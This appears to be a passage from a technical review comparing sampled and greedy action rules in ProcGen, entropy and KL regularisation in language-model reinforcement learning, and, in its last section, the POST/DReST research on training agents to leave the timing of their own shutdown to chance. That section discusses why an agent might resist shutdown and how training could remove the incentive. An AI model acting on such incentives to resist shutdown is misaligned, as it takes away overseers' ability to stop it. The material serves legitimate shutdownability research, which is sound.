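Keshari also tested every checkpoint under two action rules. The sampled rule draws each action from the policy, and the greedy rule always takes the most probable one. Comparing them shows the effect of the trained agent's randomness without changing its training. Most of the experiments with disturbed environments did not include this comparison. The table gives average returns on held-out levels, and its last column is from a further test, described below.

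| Game | Floor | Sampled | Greedy | Greedy after merging duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 14.70 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 26.07 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 2.71 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

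In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. Agents scored five times the floor when they sampled their actions and about half the floor when they acted greedily. This happened in all six runs.

Heist is a maze in which the player must find keys and open locks to reach a gem. Each level gives a reward of 10 or nothing, so scores convert directly to success rates. Sampled agents solved about 29% of levels, random play about 32% and greedy agents about 5%. The difference in score between sampled agents and random play was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.86 to 0.31), but the data don't establish that the two perform equally well. The ExpGen agents of Zisselman and colleagues solved most held-out levels, so the game is learnable.

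In FruitBot, by contrast, greedy agents scored higher in all six runs. The game scrolls, and the robot has to steer through gaps in walls, picking up fruit and avoiding other objects, which take away more points than a piece of fruit adds. Greedy agents also did better in five of six BossFight runs. The difference between the two rules was within noise in StarPilot, BigFish and Dodgeball.

Choosing between exact duplicates can't affect what happens next, so the benefit of sampling in Miner must come from the other third of the entropy, which is spread over actions with different effects. Some of those actions may have been equally good and others worse, but the study can't distinguish them because it did not estimate action values.

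With only six runs per game, moderate effects are hard to detect. Sampled BossFight agents beat the floor in every run, but the result was not significant after correction for testing eight games. This was partly because one network design averaged 2.35 and the other 0.37. The agents were also weak, with an average held-out score of 0.19 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. They were trained only briefly and without the reward normalisation used in the standard set-up.

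More training might reduce the difference between the rules by making the policies less random. Keshari extended training to 25 million steps on three games, which did not include Miner, and greedy Heist agents still scored only 0.92 on held-out levels. Those runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so they don't isolate the effect of longer training.

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, also found that neither sampling nor greedy play was consistently better. They trained 40 PPO agents on eight Atari games, again with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, and tested each agent on the game it had learned. Ordinary sampling did better than greedy play in Alien, Breakout and Freeway and worse in the other five games.

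They also tried intermediate rules, which divide the policy's logits by a test-time temperature before sampling. In Breakout, greedy agents averaged 154 points and ordinary sampling 205, but a temperature of 0.5 gave 242. In KungFuMaster, the averages were 22,803 for greedy play, 13,740 for ordinary sampling and 31,318 at a temperature of 0.1. A little randomness can evidently help even where the full amount does harm. (Picking the best of eleven rules after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat.)

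### Why greedy agents fell below chance

Keshari considers two explanations. One is that a greedy agent always takes its preferred action, even in states where the preference is almost arbitrary. If that action makes no progress, the agent repeats it until time runs out, like the deep Q-network of Ghosh and colleagues that kept guessing the same wrong label. An agent that samples its actions would eventually try something else. The three games where sampling clearly did better, Miner, CoinRun and Heist, all let an agent stay in one place or retrace its steps. In FruitBot the agent keeps moving, so it has less opportunity to get stuck.

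The other explanation is that duplicate actions divide a move's probability among several labels. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. If left has three equally likely labels, each has probability 0.2, while the single label for up has 0.4. The greedy rule picks the most probable label, so it goes up, even though the policy goes left more often. An even split among duplicates makes this error more likely, so in this case an entropy bonus that worked exactly as the theory predicts would make greedy play worse.

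To test the second explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities within each group of duplicates, took the group with the highest total, and then chose its most probable label. The agent was still deterministic, but an effect could no longer lose because its probability was divided among duplicates. The new rule gave a different effect from the ordinary greedy rule on 38% of held-out steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist.

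The average return fell in seven of the eight games, and the small rise in FruitBot was within noise. Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, and CoinRun became significantly worse than under ordinary greedy play. If split votes had been the main problem, correcting them on so many steps should have helped.

The check is not decisive because it used one fixed grouping of actions per game. It left probability split among actions that are duplicates only in certain states, a serious omission in CoinRun. It may also have merged actions that matched during random play but differ in states that only a trained agent reaches. The drop in StarPilot from 17.89 to 14.70 may be a sign of this, although it was not statistically significant. The results favour the first explanation but do not test it directly. A direct test could make a greedy agent take a random action only when it starts to repeat itself.

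### Which rule researchers use

Readers comparing published scores need to know how the agents chose their actions during evaluation. Keshari examined the released evaluation code of twelve ProcGen projects from 2019 to 2025. The eleven that test on held-out levels all sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. The twelfth trains on the full range of levels and has no held-out test.

Nine of the eleven do not explicitly specify sampling at the point where the evaluation code selects an action. Three of these sample because of a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step from training. Of the other two, UCB-DrAC, a method for altering training images, specifies sampling explicitly, and Impoola, a network design, has a documented option for it.

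The six that reuse the training step also report a running average over recent episodes. The policy keeps changing during those episodes, so the average doesn't describe any single finished agent. But their training and held-out scores come from matching procedures, so the comparison between them doesn't favour either. The audit covers code, not published results, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

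*Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a guide from the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library, instead suggests trying greedy actions when evaluating PPO and A2C because "this frequently leads to better performance". In Miner, greedy evaluation would make the agents appear to have learned nothing.

### Reading a generalisation gap

The action rule changes the generalisation gap as well as the scores. The table shows this for Heist.

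| Policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Greedy, 8 million steps | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Sampled, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Uniformly random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The gap between training and held-out scores is misleading on its own here. The greedy agents have a smaller gap than the sampled ones, but they score worse than random play on both sets of levels, and random play has the smallest gap. The sampled agents trained for 25 million steps have the largest gap because they have learned to play the training levels but still score no better than random on the held-out ones.

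Random play also scores differently on the two sets of levels because they can differ in difficulty. The difference of 0.39 here is small enough to be noise, but it illustrates why Keshari recommends measuring the random-play score on both sets. Results can also depend on which test levels are used, and ProcGen selects these at random unless the researcher fixes the seed. When Keshari compared the two network designs on held-out Heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three selections, so the same agents could appear significantly different or not.

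Cobbe and colleagues set the zero point of their scale by training a policy that could not see the screen. Such a policy can still learn a useful habit, such as running right in CoinRun, where it scores 5 and random play scores 3.28. The sampled agents score 5.72 in CoinRun, which is well above random play but only slightly above the blind policy. In Dodgeball they score 1.09, below the blind policy's 1.5.

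## Language models: whether equally correct answers keep equal chances

Reinforcement learning does not normally give a language model's equally correct answers equal probability. The usual KL penalty preserves their relative probabilities from the original model, and training often concentrates probability on fewer of them. An entropy bonus should in theory even out the answers, but in practice researchers apply it to single tokens, where much of the added randomness can go to wrong or meaningless words.

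### Tokens, responses and rewards

A language model writes a response one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary size as about 150,000 tokens, compared with roughly ten actions in an Atari game.

A language model usually receives its reward once, at the end of a response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method for mathematics and programming, a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Two responses that reach the correct answer therefore earn the same reward, whether they use different methods or differ only by a comma. If we treat the whole response as a single action, the softmax results for one decision apply directly, with the original model as the reference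 policy π₀.

### What a KL penalty does to tied answers

For example, a prompt might have two correct responses with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03 under the original model, a ratio of 10 to 1. With an entropy bonus of weight α and a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy raises this ratio to the power λ/(α + λ).

| Regularisation | Ratio after training |
|---|---|
| KL penalty alone, any weight | 10 to 1 |
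| KL penalty and entropy bonus, equal weights | 3.2 to 1 |
| Entropy bonus three times the KL penalty | 1.8 to 1 |
| Entropy bonus alone | 1 to 1 |

With a KL penalty alone at λ = 0.1, wrong responses almost disappear and the two correct ones end at 91% and 9%. Both correct responses have tripled in probability, so the ratio between them stays the same. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests an intuition for this, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Equal evidence for two responses does not change their odds relative to each other.

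Dropping the KL penalty would make the two correct responses equally likely, but it would also lose the knowledge that keeps nonsense rare. At α = 0.1, each wrong response would be very unlikely, but a million of them together would be 23 times as likely as the two correct ones combined. A language model can write far more than a million wrong responses.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive a general formula for any two responses:

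log(π*₁ / π*₂) = log(π₀₁ / π₀₂) + (r₁ − r₂)/λ.

When the rewards differ, the last term can far outweigh the others. At λ = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. A weak KL penalty therefore preserves the original proportions among responses with exactly equal rewards, but nearly eliminates responses that score slightly lower.

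Reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't even out the chances of equally correct responses, although many researchers expected it to keep more variety. The optimum then gives each response a probability of λπ₀/(Λ − r), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so two responses with the same reward again keep their original ratio of probabilities.

Papers use "mode collapse" in different senses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models (2025)* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻¹². The theorem therefore does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues.

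### One or two

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to output a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Either number received a reward of 1 if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers, whatever the weight of the penalty. In most runs that number was 1, which the original model already produced more often.

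This outcome is more extreme than the formula predicts, unless the original preference was already extreme, because the exact optimum keeps the original ratio between the two numbers' probabilities. Sampling noise is a likely reason for the difference, since it can push a policy onto one of several correct outputs even when all of them start out equally likely.

Their remedy changes the reward. In each batch, it finds the good response z that the original model considers most likely, and gives every other good response y the reward

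r(z) + λ(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).

In the earlier example at λ = 0.1, the rarer response would receive a reward of 1.23 instead of 1, which cancels its tenfold disadvantage. The method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In many runs of the number task, the model trained with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

The gains were smaller on open-ended tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and counted how many distinct kinds of response it gave to each test prompt. The original model averaged 4.01, ordinary GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) 3.96, and the two versions of MARA 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the last version's gain was clearly larger than the noise. On a measure based on the meaning of the responses, MARA showed no gain over GRPO.

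In a drug-design task, MARA found more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 on average), but they fell into fewer structural groups (59 against 67). The formula equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, so a large family of near-identical molecules can still receive most of the total probability.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a model's token choices usually drops fast during training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this consistently in runs that did nothing to prevent it. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, across eleven open models trained without a KL penalty, the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual improvement.

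Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given set-up. Performance then has a ceiling of b − a, reached when no entropy is left.

They trace the decline to a covariance. For a small update that changes each token's logit by Δz, entropy changes by approximately

−Cov(log π, Δz),

with tokens weighted by their current probabilities. Consider three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the logit of the likeliest by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.023 nats, and raising that of the least likely by 0.1 increases it by 0.014. Models mostly sample tokens they already favour, so when a response turns out correct, training mostly strengthens those.

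Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, checked this by training only on tokens from responses that scored above their group's average, or only on tokens from those that scored below it. Entropy ended at 0.015 with the above-average responses and 0.884 with the below-average ones. Average accuracy on mathematics was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

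Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. The fitted curve therefore doesn't prove that a model must lose entropy to improve.

Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to slow the decline, both aimed at the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov blocks updates to some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The *Recipe* page (2025) in the documentation of verl, a training library, reports that average scores rose from 38.6 to 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov on a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 50.3 and 52.2 on a 32-billion-parameter model. When Jin and colleagues ran both methods on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, average accuracy was no higher than with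 GRPO, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 71.3% to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov.

### The update-equation argument

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute the problem to the formula for the advantage. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. For a single decision, PPO's advantage is the reward minus the estimated value of the state, V. Their simplified version starts with equal probabilities and V = 0, adds the advantage to the sampled word's logit, and then sets V to the latest reward.

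| Word sampled | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.73 |
| party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.82 |
| party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.82 |
| wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.88 |

Each time "party" lowers V, the reward for the next "wedding" is above V again, so "wedding" is strengthened again. This can continue without limit, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

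Turner and Einhorn propose action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), which subtracts the estimated value of the chosen action, Q(s, a), instead of V. The first "wedding" still adds 1 to its logit and the first "party" adds 0.5, but then both rewards match their predictions and the updates stop, leaving "wedding" at 62%. In general, this simple version multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(reward) and then normalises, which is also the optimum under a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the starting policy. It would therefore stop one answer from taking all the probability but leave the 10 to 1 ratio between two correct answers unchanged.

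The post's example depends on unequal rewards. If both words earned 1, the probability of the first one sampled would rise to 73%, V would become 1, and every later advantage would be zero, so the updates would stop. In realistic training, equally good responses become unequally likely because worse responses keep the updates going and sampling adds noise.

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a tiny transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect", which played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned to alternate between the two, which was the best strategy. ACTDE began by alternating with high probability, then drifted over 10,000 epochs, apparently towards choosing at random, though results varied between its ten trials. Because one strategy was strictly best, PPO was right to settle on it, and the experiment gives little evidence about how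 either method treats equally good actions. The write-up describes convergence to uniform policies as "a live possibility" that would be disappointing. A planned comparison on text adventures failed because the language models couldn't learn the game.

One commenter blamed poor exploration instead and attributed the oscillation in V to the fixed learning rate, which was 1 in the example. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a fixed learning rate. The commenter is right that the oscillation isn't essential. If V always equalled the policy's true average, "wedding" would still have an advantage of 0.5 times the probability of "party", and its lead would keep growing, but more slowly.

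Another reply pointed out that people often want collapse, for instance away from actions that might injure a co-worker. A third preferred KL and entropy regularisation because their optimal policies are easy to work out. It added that an earlier algorithm, Q-Prop, also used an action-dependent baseline, and that later researchers traced its benefit to a bug. Turner now thinks training on human feedback is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he believed when he wrote the argument.

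### Adding an entropy bonus

The obvious response to entropy collapse is to add a bonus for the entropy of each token choice, as in PPO, but the bonus is useful only within a narrow range of coefficients. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without trouble at a coefficient of 0.001. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, and the model chose almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary, writing strings of meaningless tokens.

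Evening out a 60 to 40 split between two good words raises entropy by only 0.020 nats. If the split is already even, spreading 1% of the probability across the other 150,000 tokens raises it by 0.168 nats, about eight times as much. With a large vocabulary, an entropy bonus therefore rewards giving nonsense tokens a little probability far more than it rewards evenness between good options, and only the training reward counteracts this.

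Small leaks add up over a long response. Huang and colleagues note that if each token has a probability ε of being invalid, a response of T tokens stays valid with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, that is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and under 2% for 4,096. (A model can sometimes recover from a bad token, so the formula overstates the damage.)

One experiment tested how the maximum response length changes the effect of an entropy bonus, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, mild bonuses raised accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but at limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient tested lowered it. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens. At a limit of 512 tokens, the same coefficient lowered it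 from 64.1% to zero.

In other studies, mild, plain entropy bonuses mostly left accuracy unchanged. In *DyJR (2026)*, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 29.8% without the bonus and 29.7% with it. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR (2026)* likewise found that a uniform bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy. A reward for maximum entropy, which makes entropy a goal in itself, did worse in *ETR (2026)*, producing responses of the maximum length and accuracy near zero.

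An adaptive bonus avoids the explosion. Jin and colleagues used one that switches on only when entropy falls below a target. Its coefficient rises while entropy is too low and falls otherwise. They trained only on mathematics and tested on mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The table gives average accuracy, followed by the percentage of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

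| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 20.4 / 68.4 | 13.2 / 55.3 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 21.1 / 52.5 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 / 72.1 | 19.2 / 51.0 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 51.1 |

The higher target left average accuracy on mathematics about the same and helped the model solve a few more problems at least once. Some of these differences are tiny, since each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. On the other tasks, the model with the bonus did worse by both measures. Average accuracy fell from 12.4% to 6.3% in programming but barely changed in instruction-following. The results therefore show no sign of the benefit on unfamiliar problems that agents had on new game levels. Every trained model in the study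 also solved fewer of the unfamiliar tasks in 64 attempts than the original model did.

The entropy bonus did improve calibration. GRPO raised the probability the model gave to both its correct and incorrect responses, and narrowed the gap between them. A positive entropy coefficient reduced both effects.

*Diversity Over Frequency (2026)* reports a clearer success with an adaptive bonus, for models that reason about images and can call tools to inspect them. The bonus gave the highest accuracy of the training variants, 62.9%. A fixed coefficient was brittle in that set-up too, and larger values led to mixed languages and repetitive loops.

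### Restricting the bonus to some tokens

Several groups have designed entropy bonuses to avoid making nonsensical tokens more likely. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, computes entropy over only the most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. It applies the bonus only at the positions in a response where this entropy is highest, which tend to hold words that direct the reasoning, such as "Then" or "Once". Its target is the entropy measured at the start of training, not the maximum.

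Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.2% after training without an entropy bonus, 44.5% with a plain entropy bonus and 46.1% with SIREN. Majority voting over many responses widened the gap, raising the scores to 48.7%, 49.2% and 54.6%. Voting is more accurate when a model's errors are spread over many wrong answers, so SIREN's larger lead may come as much from more varied mistakes as from more varied solutions.

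Huang and colleagues apply the entropy bonus at every position but only among plausible tokens, either the two most probable or the smallest set that covers 99% of the probability. They report better results than with a plain bonus on mathematics, Countdown and a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. The two-token version also favours an even split when only one continuation is right, because it doesn't check whether the second token is a good choice. The 99% version applies no bonus when a single token has more than 99% of the probability.

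*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms (2025)* attributes the benefit of such restrictions to reduced bias. An entropy bonus over the full vocabulary pulls every token towards a probability of 1/150,000, which is a poor target when only a few tokens are good. In the paper's toy problem, a bonus over only the top tokens helped even with five or fewer optimal actions, where the full-vocabulary bonus did not.

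A method can include entropy in its formula without preserving it. *Reasoning with Exploration (2025)* adds an entropy term to the advantage, so that tokens chosen under uncertainty count for more. When Jin and colleagues tested this method against plain GRPO, it ended with slightly lower entropy (0.017) and slightly higher average accuracy on mathematics (45.5%).

### Why token entropy misses the split between answers

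None of these bonuses involves comparing one correct answer with another. If a problem has two correct methods, A with nine possible phrasings and B with one, entropy over complete texts is highest, at 2.303 nats, when all ten phrasings are equally likely. The model then uses method A 90% of the time. Splitting probability evenly between the methods gives at most 1.792 nats. Duplicate actions in video games cause the same distortion, and path counting produces it whenever the entropy bonus is part of the reward.

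An entropy term in the loss, the usual form for language models, has the same problem if A can open with nine different words and B with only one. It also gives very little weight to any single choice, however important. An even split between two methods at one token of a 1,000-token response adds 0.0007 nats to the average per-token entropy, less than slight variation between synonyms throughout the text would add.

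Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these sources of randomness. Let Y be the full response, p the probability that it is correct, and R whether it is. Then

H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y | correct) + (1 − p) H(Y | wrong).

The entropy of correct responses divides further into entropy between solution methods and entropy between write-ups of the same method, plus a term for responses that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A fall in total entropy may therefore mean fewer mistakes, more standard wording or the loss of a valid method. *The Illusion of Diversity (2026)* adds that wrong responses vastly outnumber right ones, so maximising entropy over whole responses tends to spread probability over errors.

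Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, with one run each. At the end of all twelve runs, token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones. When they compared only questions with enough responses of both kinds, the difference was statistically clear in ten runs. Much of the entropy that an entropy bonus preserves may therefore be uncertainty in responses that reach a wrong answer.

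Entropy also did not predict which method would do best. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61% and 71% on a set of 500 mathematics problems at the two model sizes. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at the smaller size, but at the larger size its training broke down, and its score on the same problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

To measure directly how evenly models used different strategies, Yu and colleagues had a language model sort valid solutions by their core strategy, and people checked a sample of its decisions. They computed an effective number of strategies, exp(entropy over strategies), which is 2 for an even split between two strategies and 1.38 for a 90 to 10 split. This number fell during training at every endpoint with enough data to report. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts,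 but Yu and colleagues treat that link as exploratory. They did not include a plain entropy bonus among their six training methods, so the study does not show whether one would have kept the correct strategies more even.

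## Experiments that reward even choice directly

Agents can learn to choose almost evenly between two options of unequal value if their reward falls when they repeat a choice. Researchers have used such a reward to train agents that leave the time of their own shutdown to chance. In small grid games, much of this evenness carried over to layouts the agents had never seen. The agents also scored higher than ordinary agents on one measure of performance in these new layouts, but the experiments don't show that randomness was the reason.

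### Leaving the time of shutdown to chance

An agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing that reason by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

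In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In a simple game, an agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) therefore picks a trajectory length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

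Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing evenly between lengths wouldn't lead the agent to choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They say that, in the wider world, an action only changes the odds of early or late shutdown and never makes either impossible. They compare the agent to a customer in an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer who is content to let the wheel decide won't pay a dollar to bias it. Similarly, a POST agent wouldn't use time, energy or computing power to shift the odds of early or late shutdown. Resisting shutdown almost always uses some of these, so the agent wouldn't resist.

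This argument requires random choice but not an even split, since spending resources to change the odds of a slightly biased coin is as wasteful as doing so for a fair one. The behavioural definition of preference isn't enough for the argument. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it has no preferences by that definition, yet it still favours spending resources on better odds whenever that raises its expected reward. Thornley and colleagues therefore also assume that a capable agent won't spend resources to shift the odds between outcomes it would leave to chance. They argue that training would remove such waste.

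### A reward that falls with repetition

To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues designed the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins until a fixed number of steps has passed. Entering one particular cell presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and each run is called a mini-episode. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

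λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect within the chosen length. If the agent had divided its earlier mini-episodes equally, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. The formula therefore reduces the reward for a length the agent has chosen more often than that and increases it for one chosen less often.

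Suppose the short run has a coin worth 2, the long run has a coin worth 4, and the agent always collects the coin. Then c/m is 1 for both lengths. With λ = 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

| Mini-episode | Earlier choices | Reward for long | Reward for short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | long | 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 | 0.9^−0.5 = 1.054 |
| 3 | long, long | 0.9^1 = 0.900 | 0.9^−1 = 1.111 |
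| 3 | long, short | 1 | 1 |

Choosing long three times earns 2.85, while long, long, short earns 3.06.

An agent that remembered its earlier runs could exploit this without any randomness. Over 32 mini-episodes, 16 long runs followed by 16 short ones would earn 36.9. The agent therefore gets no information about earlier runs, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. Under that restriction, the expected totals over 32 mini-episodes are

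| Probability of long | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 |
| 0.88 | 24.0 |
| 0.6 | 32.2 |
| 0.5 | 32.7 |

Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one mini-episode, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible given that length. As with entropy regularisation, the incentive to even out the choice is strong when the policy almost always picks one length and weak when it is already close to an even split.

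### How this differs from an entropy bonus

With rewards of 2 and 4, a softmax policy at a temperature of 1 chooses the long option 88% of the time. Part of the difference comes from dividing by m, which makes the unequal rewards equal. An entropy bonus would also lead to an even split between options with equal rewards.

However, an entropy bonus on actions adds randomness to every move. Suppose only one of the agent's four possible final moves reaches its coin. If we treat this as a separate decision at a temperature of 1, the agent misses the coin worth 4 about 5% of the time and the coin worth 2 about 29% of the time. Raising the temperature to 4.9 would make the agent choose the long length 60% of the time and the short one 40%, but it would then miss the more valuable coin 57% of the time. The same-length reward does not increase with randomness within a length, so the best policy still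 makes the final move precisely.

It also doesn't require an even split at any particular move. If the agent passes two places where it can turn off towards the button, turning off with probability 29% at each gives about a 50% chance of a long run. Thornley and colleagues observed agents spreading the choice over several moves like this in a grid with many chances to choose. In another grid, the agents moved deterministically until the last possible moment and only then chose at random.

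The method also tolerates errors in m. Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m in a grid with one coin worth 1 and another worth between 0.01 and 100. When the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, the entropy of the choice of length stayed above 0.5 bits, so the favoured length had a probability of at most about 89%. A softmax policy at a temperature of 1 would favour a reward of 10 over a reward of 1 by about 8,100 to 1.

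### Neutrality, usefulness and forgone coins

The researchers score agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the distribution over lengths, in bits, so an even split between two lengths scores 1. Usefulness is

Σ Pr(length l) × (expected coins given l / most coins possible given l).

An agent that always takes the best coin available within its chosen length has a usefulness of 1, however it chooses the length.

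Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure hides a large loss of reward. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that splits its choices evenly collects 3 on average, while one that always chooses the long run collects 4. If the long run offered 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, yet both agents would score 1 for usefulness. Thorstad compares the reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, jailed or not, they would be better off having kept the money. This leaves out how paying the tax affects the chance of jail, just as the usefulness measure leaves out the agent's control over how long it runs.

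The researchers acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they chose their measure because an agent that maximised expected coins would prefer longer runs. The grid experiments don't test Thornley's argument that, in uncertain environments, a POST agent would maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths, and could still do useful work.

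Thorstad also questions whether the drawback is necessary. An agent that cared about human preferences might treat a shutdown request as a good reason to stop, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments do not fully show that capable agents would resist shutdown in catastrophic cases. Another concern is that instilling POST reliably might be as hard as giving an agent the right goals. Its proponents expect it to be easier because the rule is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe.

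### From single grids to new ones

Thornley and colleagues began with agents that stored separate action probabilities for each situation in a single grid. In their main grid, ten agents trained with the same-length reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten agents with an ordinary reward, simply the value of the coins, averaged 0.20 and 0.94. Results were similar in eight other grids. In one of them, each length offered a coin of equal value, and the ordinary agents consistently chose the shorter run. (The discount factor was 0.9, so any difference in the time needed to reach the coins would have broken the tie.)

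These agents never faced a new grid, so Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They used PPO and A2C, with five runs per method and 100 million steps per run. The grids were small enough that they could calculate both measures from the policy's probabilities.

| Method and reward | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, held-out | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, held-out |
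|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, same-length | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, same-length | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The ordinary PPO agents had an entropy coefficient of 0.015 but still chose one length almost every time. This fits the theory, because a difference of even one coin is far larger than a temperature of 0.015.

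In a single grid, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean a split of about 79 to 21. An average of 0.75 doesn't show how even the typical choice was, because it could also come from perfectly even choice in three-quarters of the grids and completely one-sided choice in the rest.

The held-out scores are direct evidence that even choice can carry over to new states, because training in one set of grids doesn't determine a network's probabilities in another. Even choice may carry over more easily when it is rewarded directly than when it results from an entropy bonus. The same-length reward favours an even split in every training grid, whatever the coins are worth, whereas an entropy bonus favours one only between actions of nearly equal value.

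Variety in training was important. In a shorter experiment of 20 million steps, Cullen and colleagues trained PPO agents with the same-length reward on three sets of grids, all built from the same 34 designs.

| Training grids | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, held-out | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
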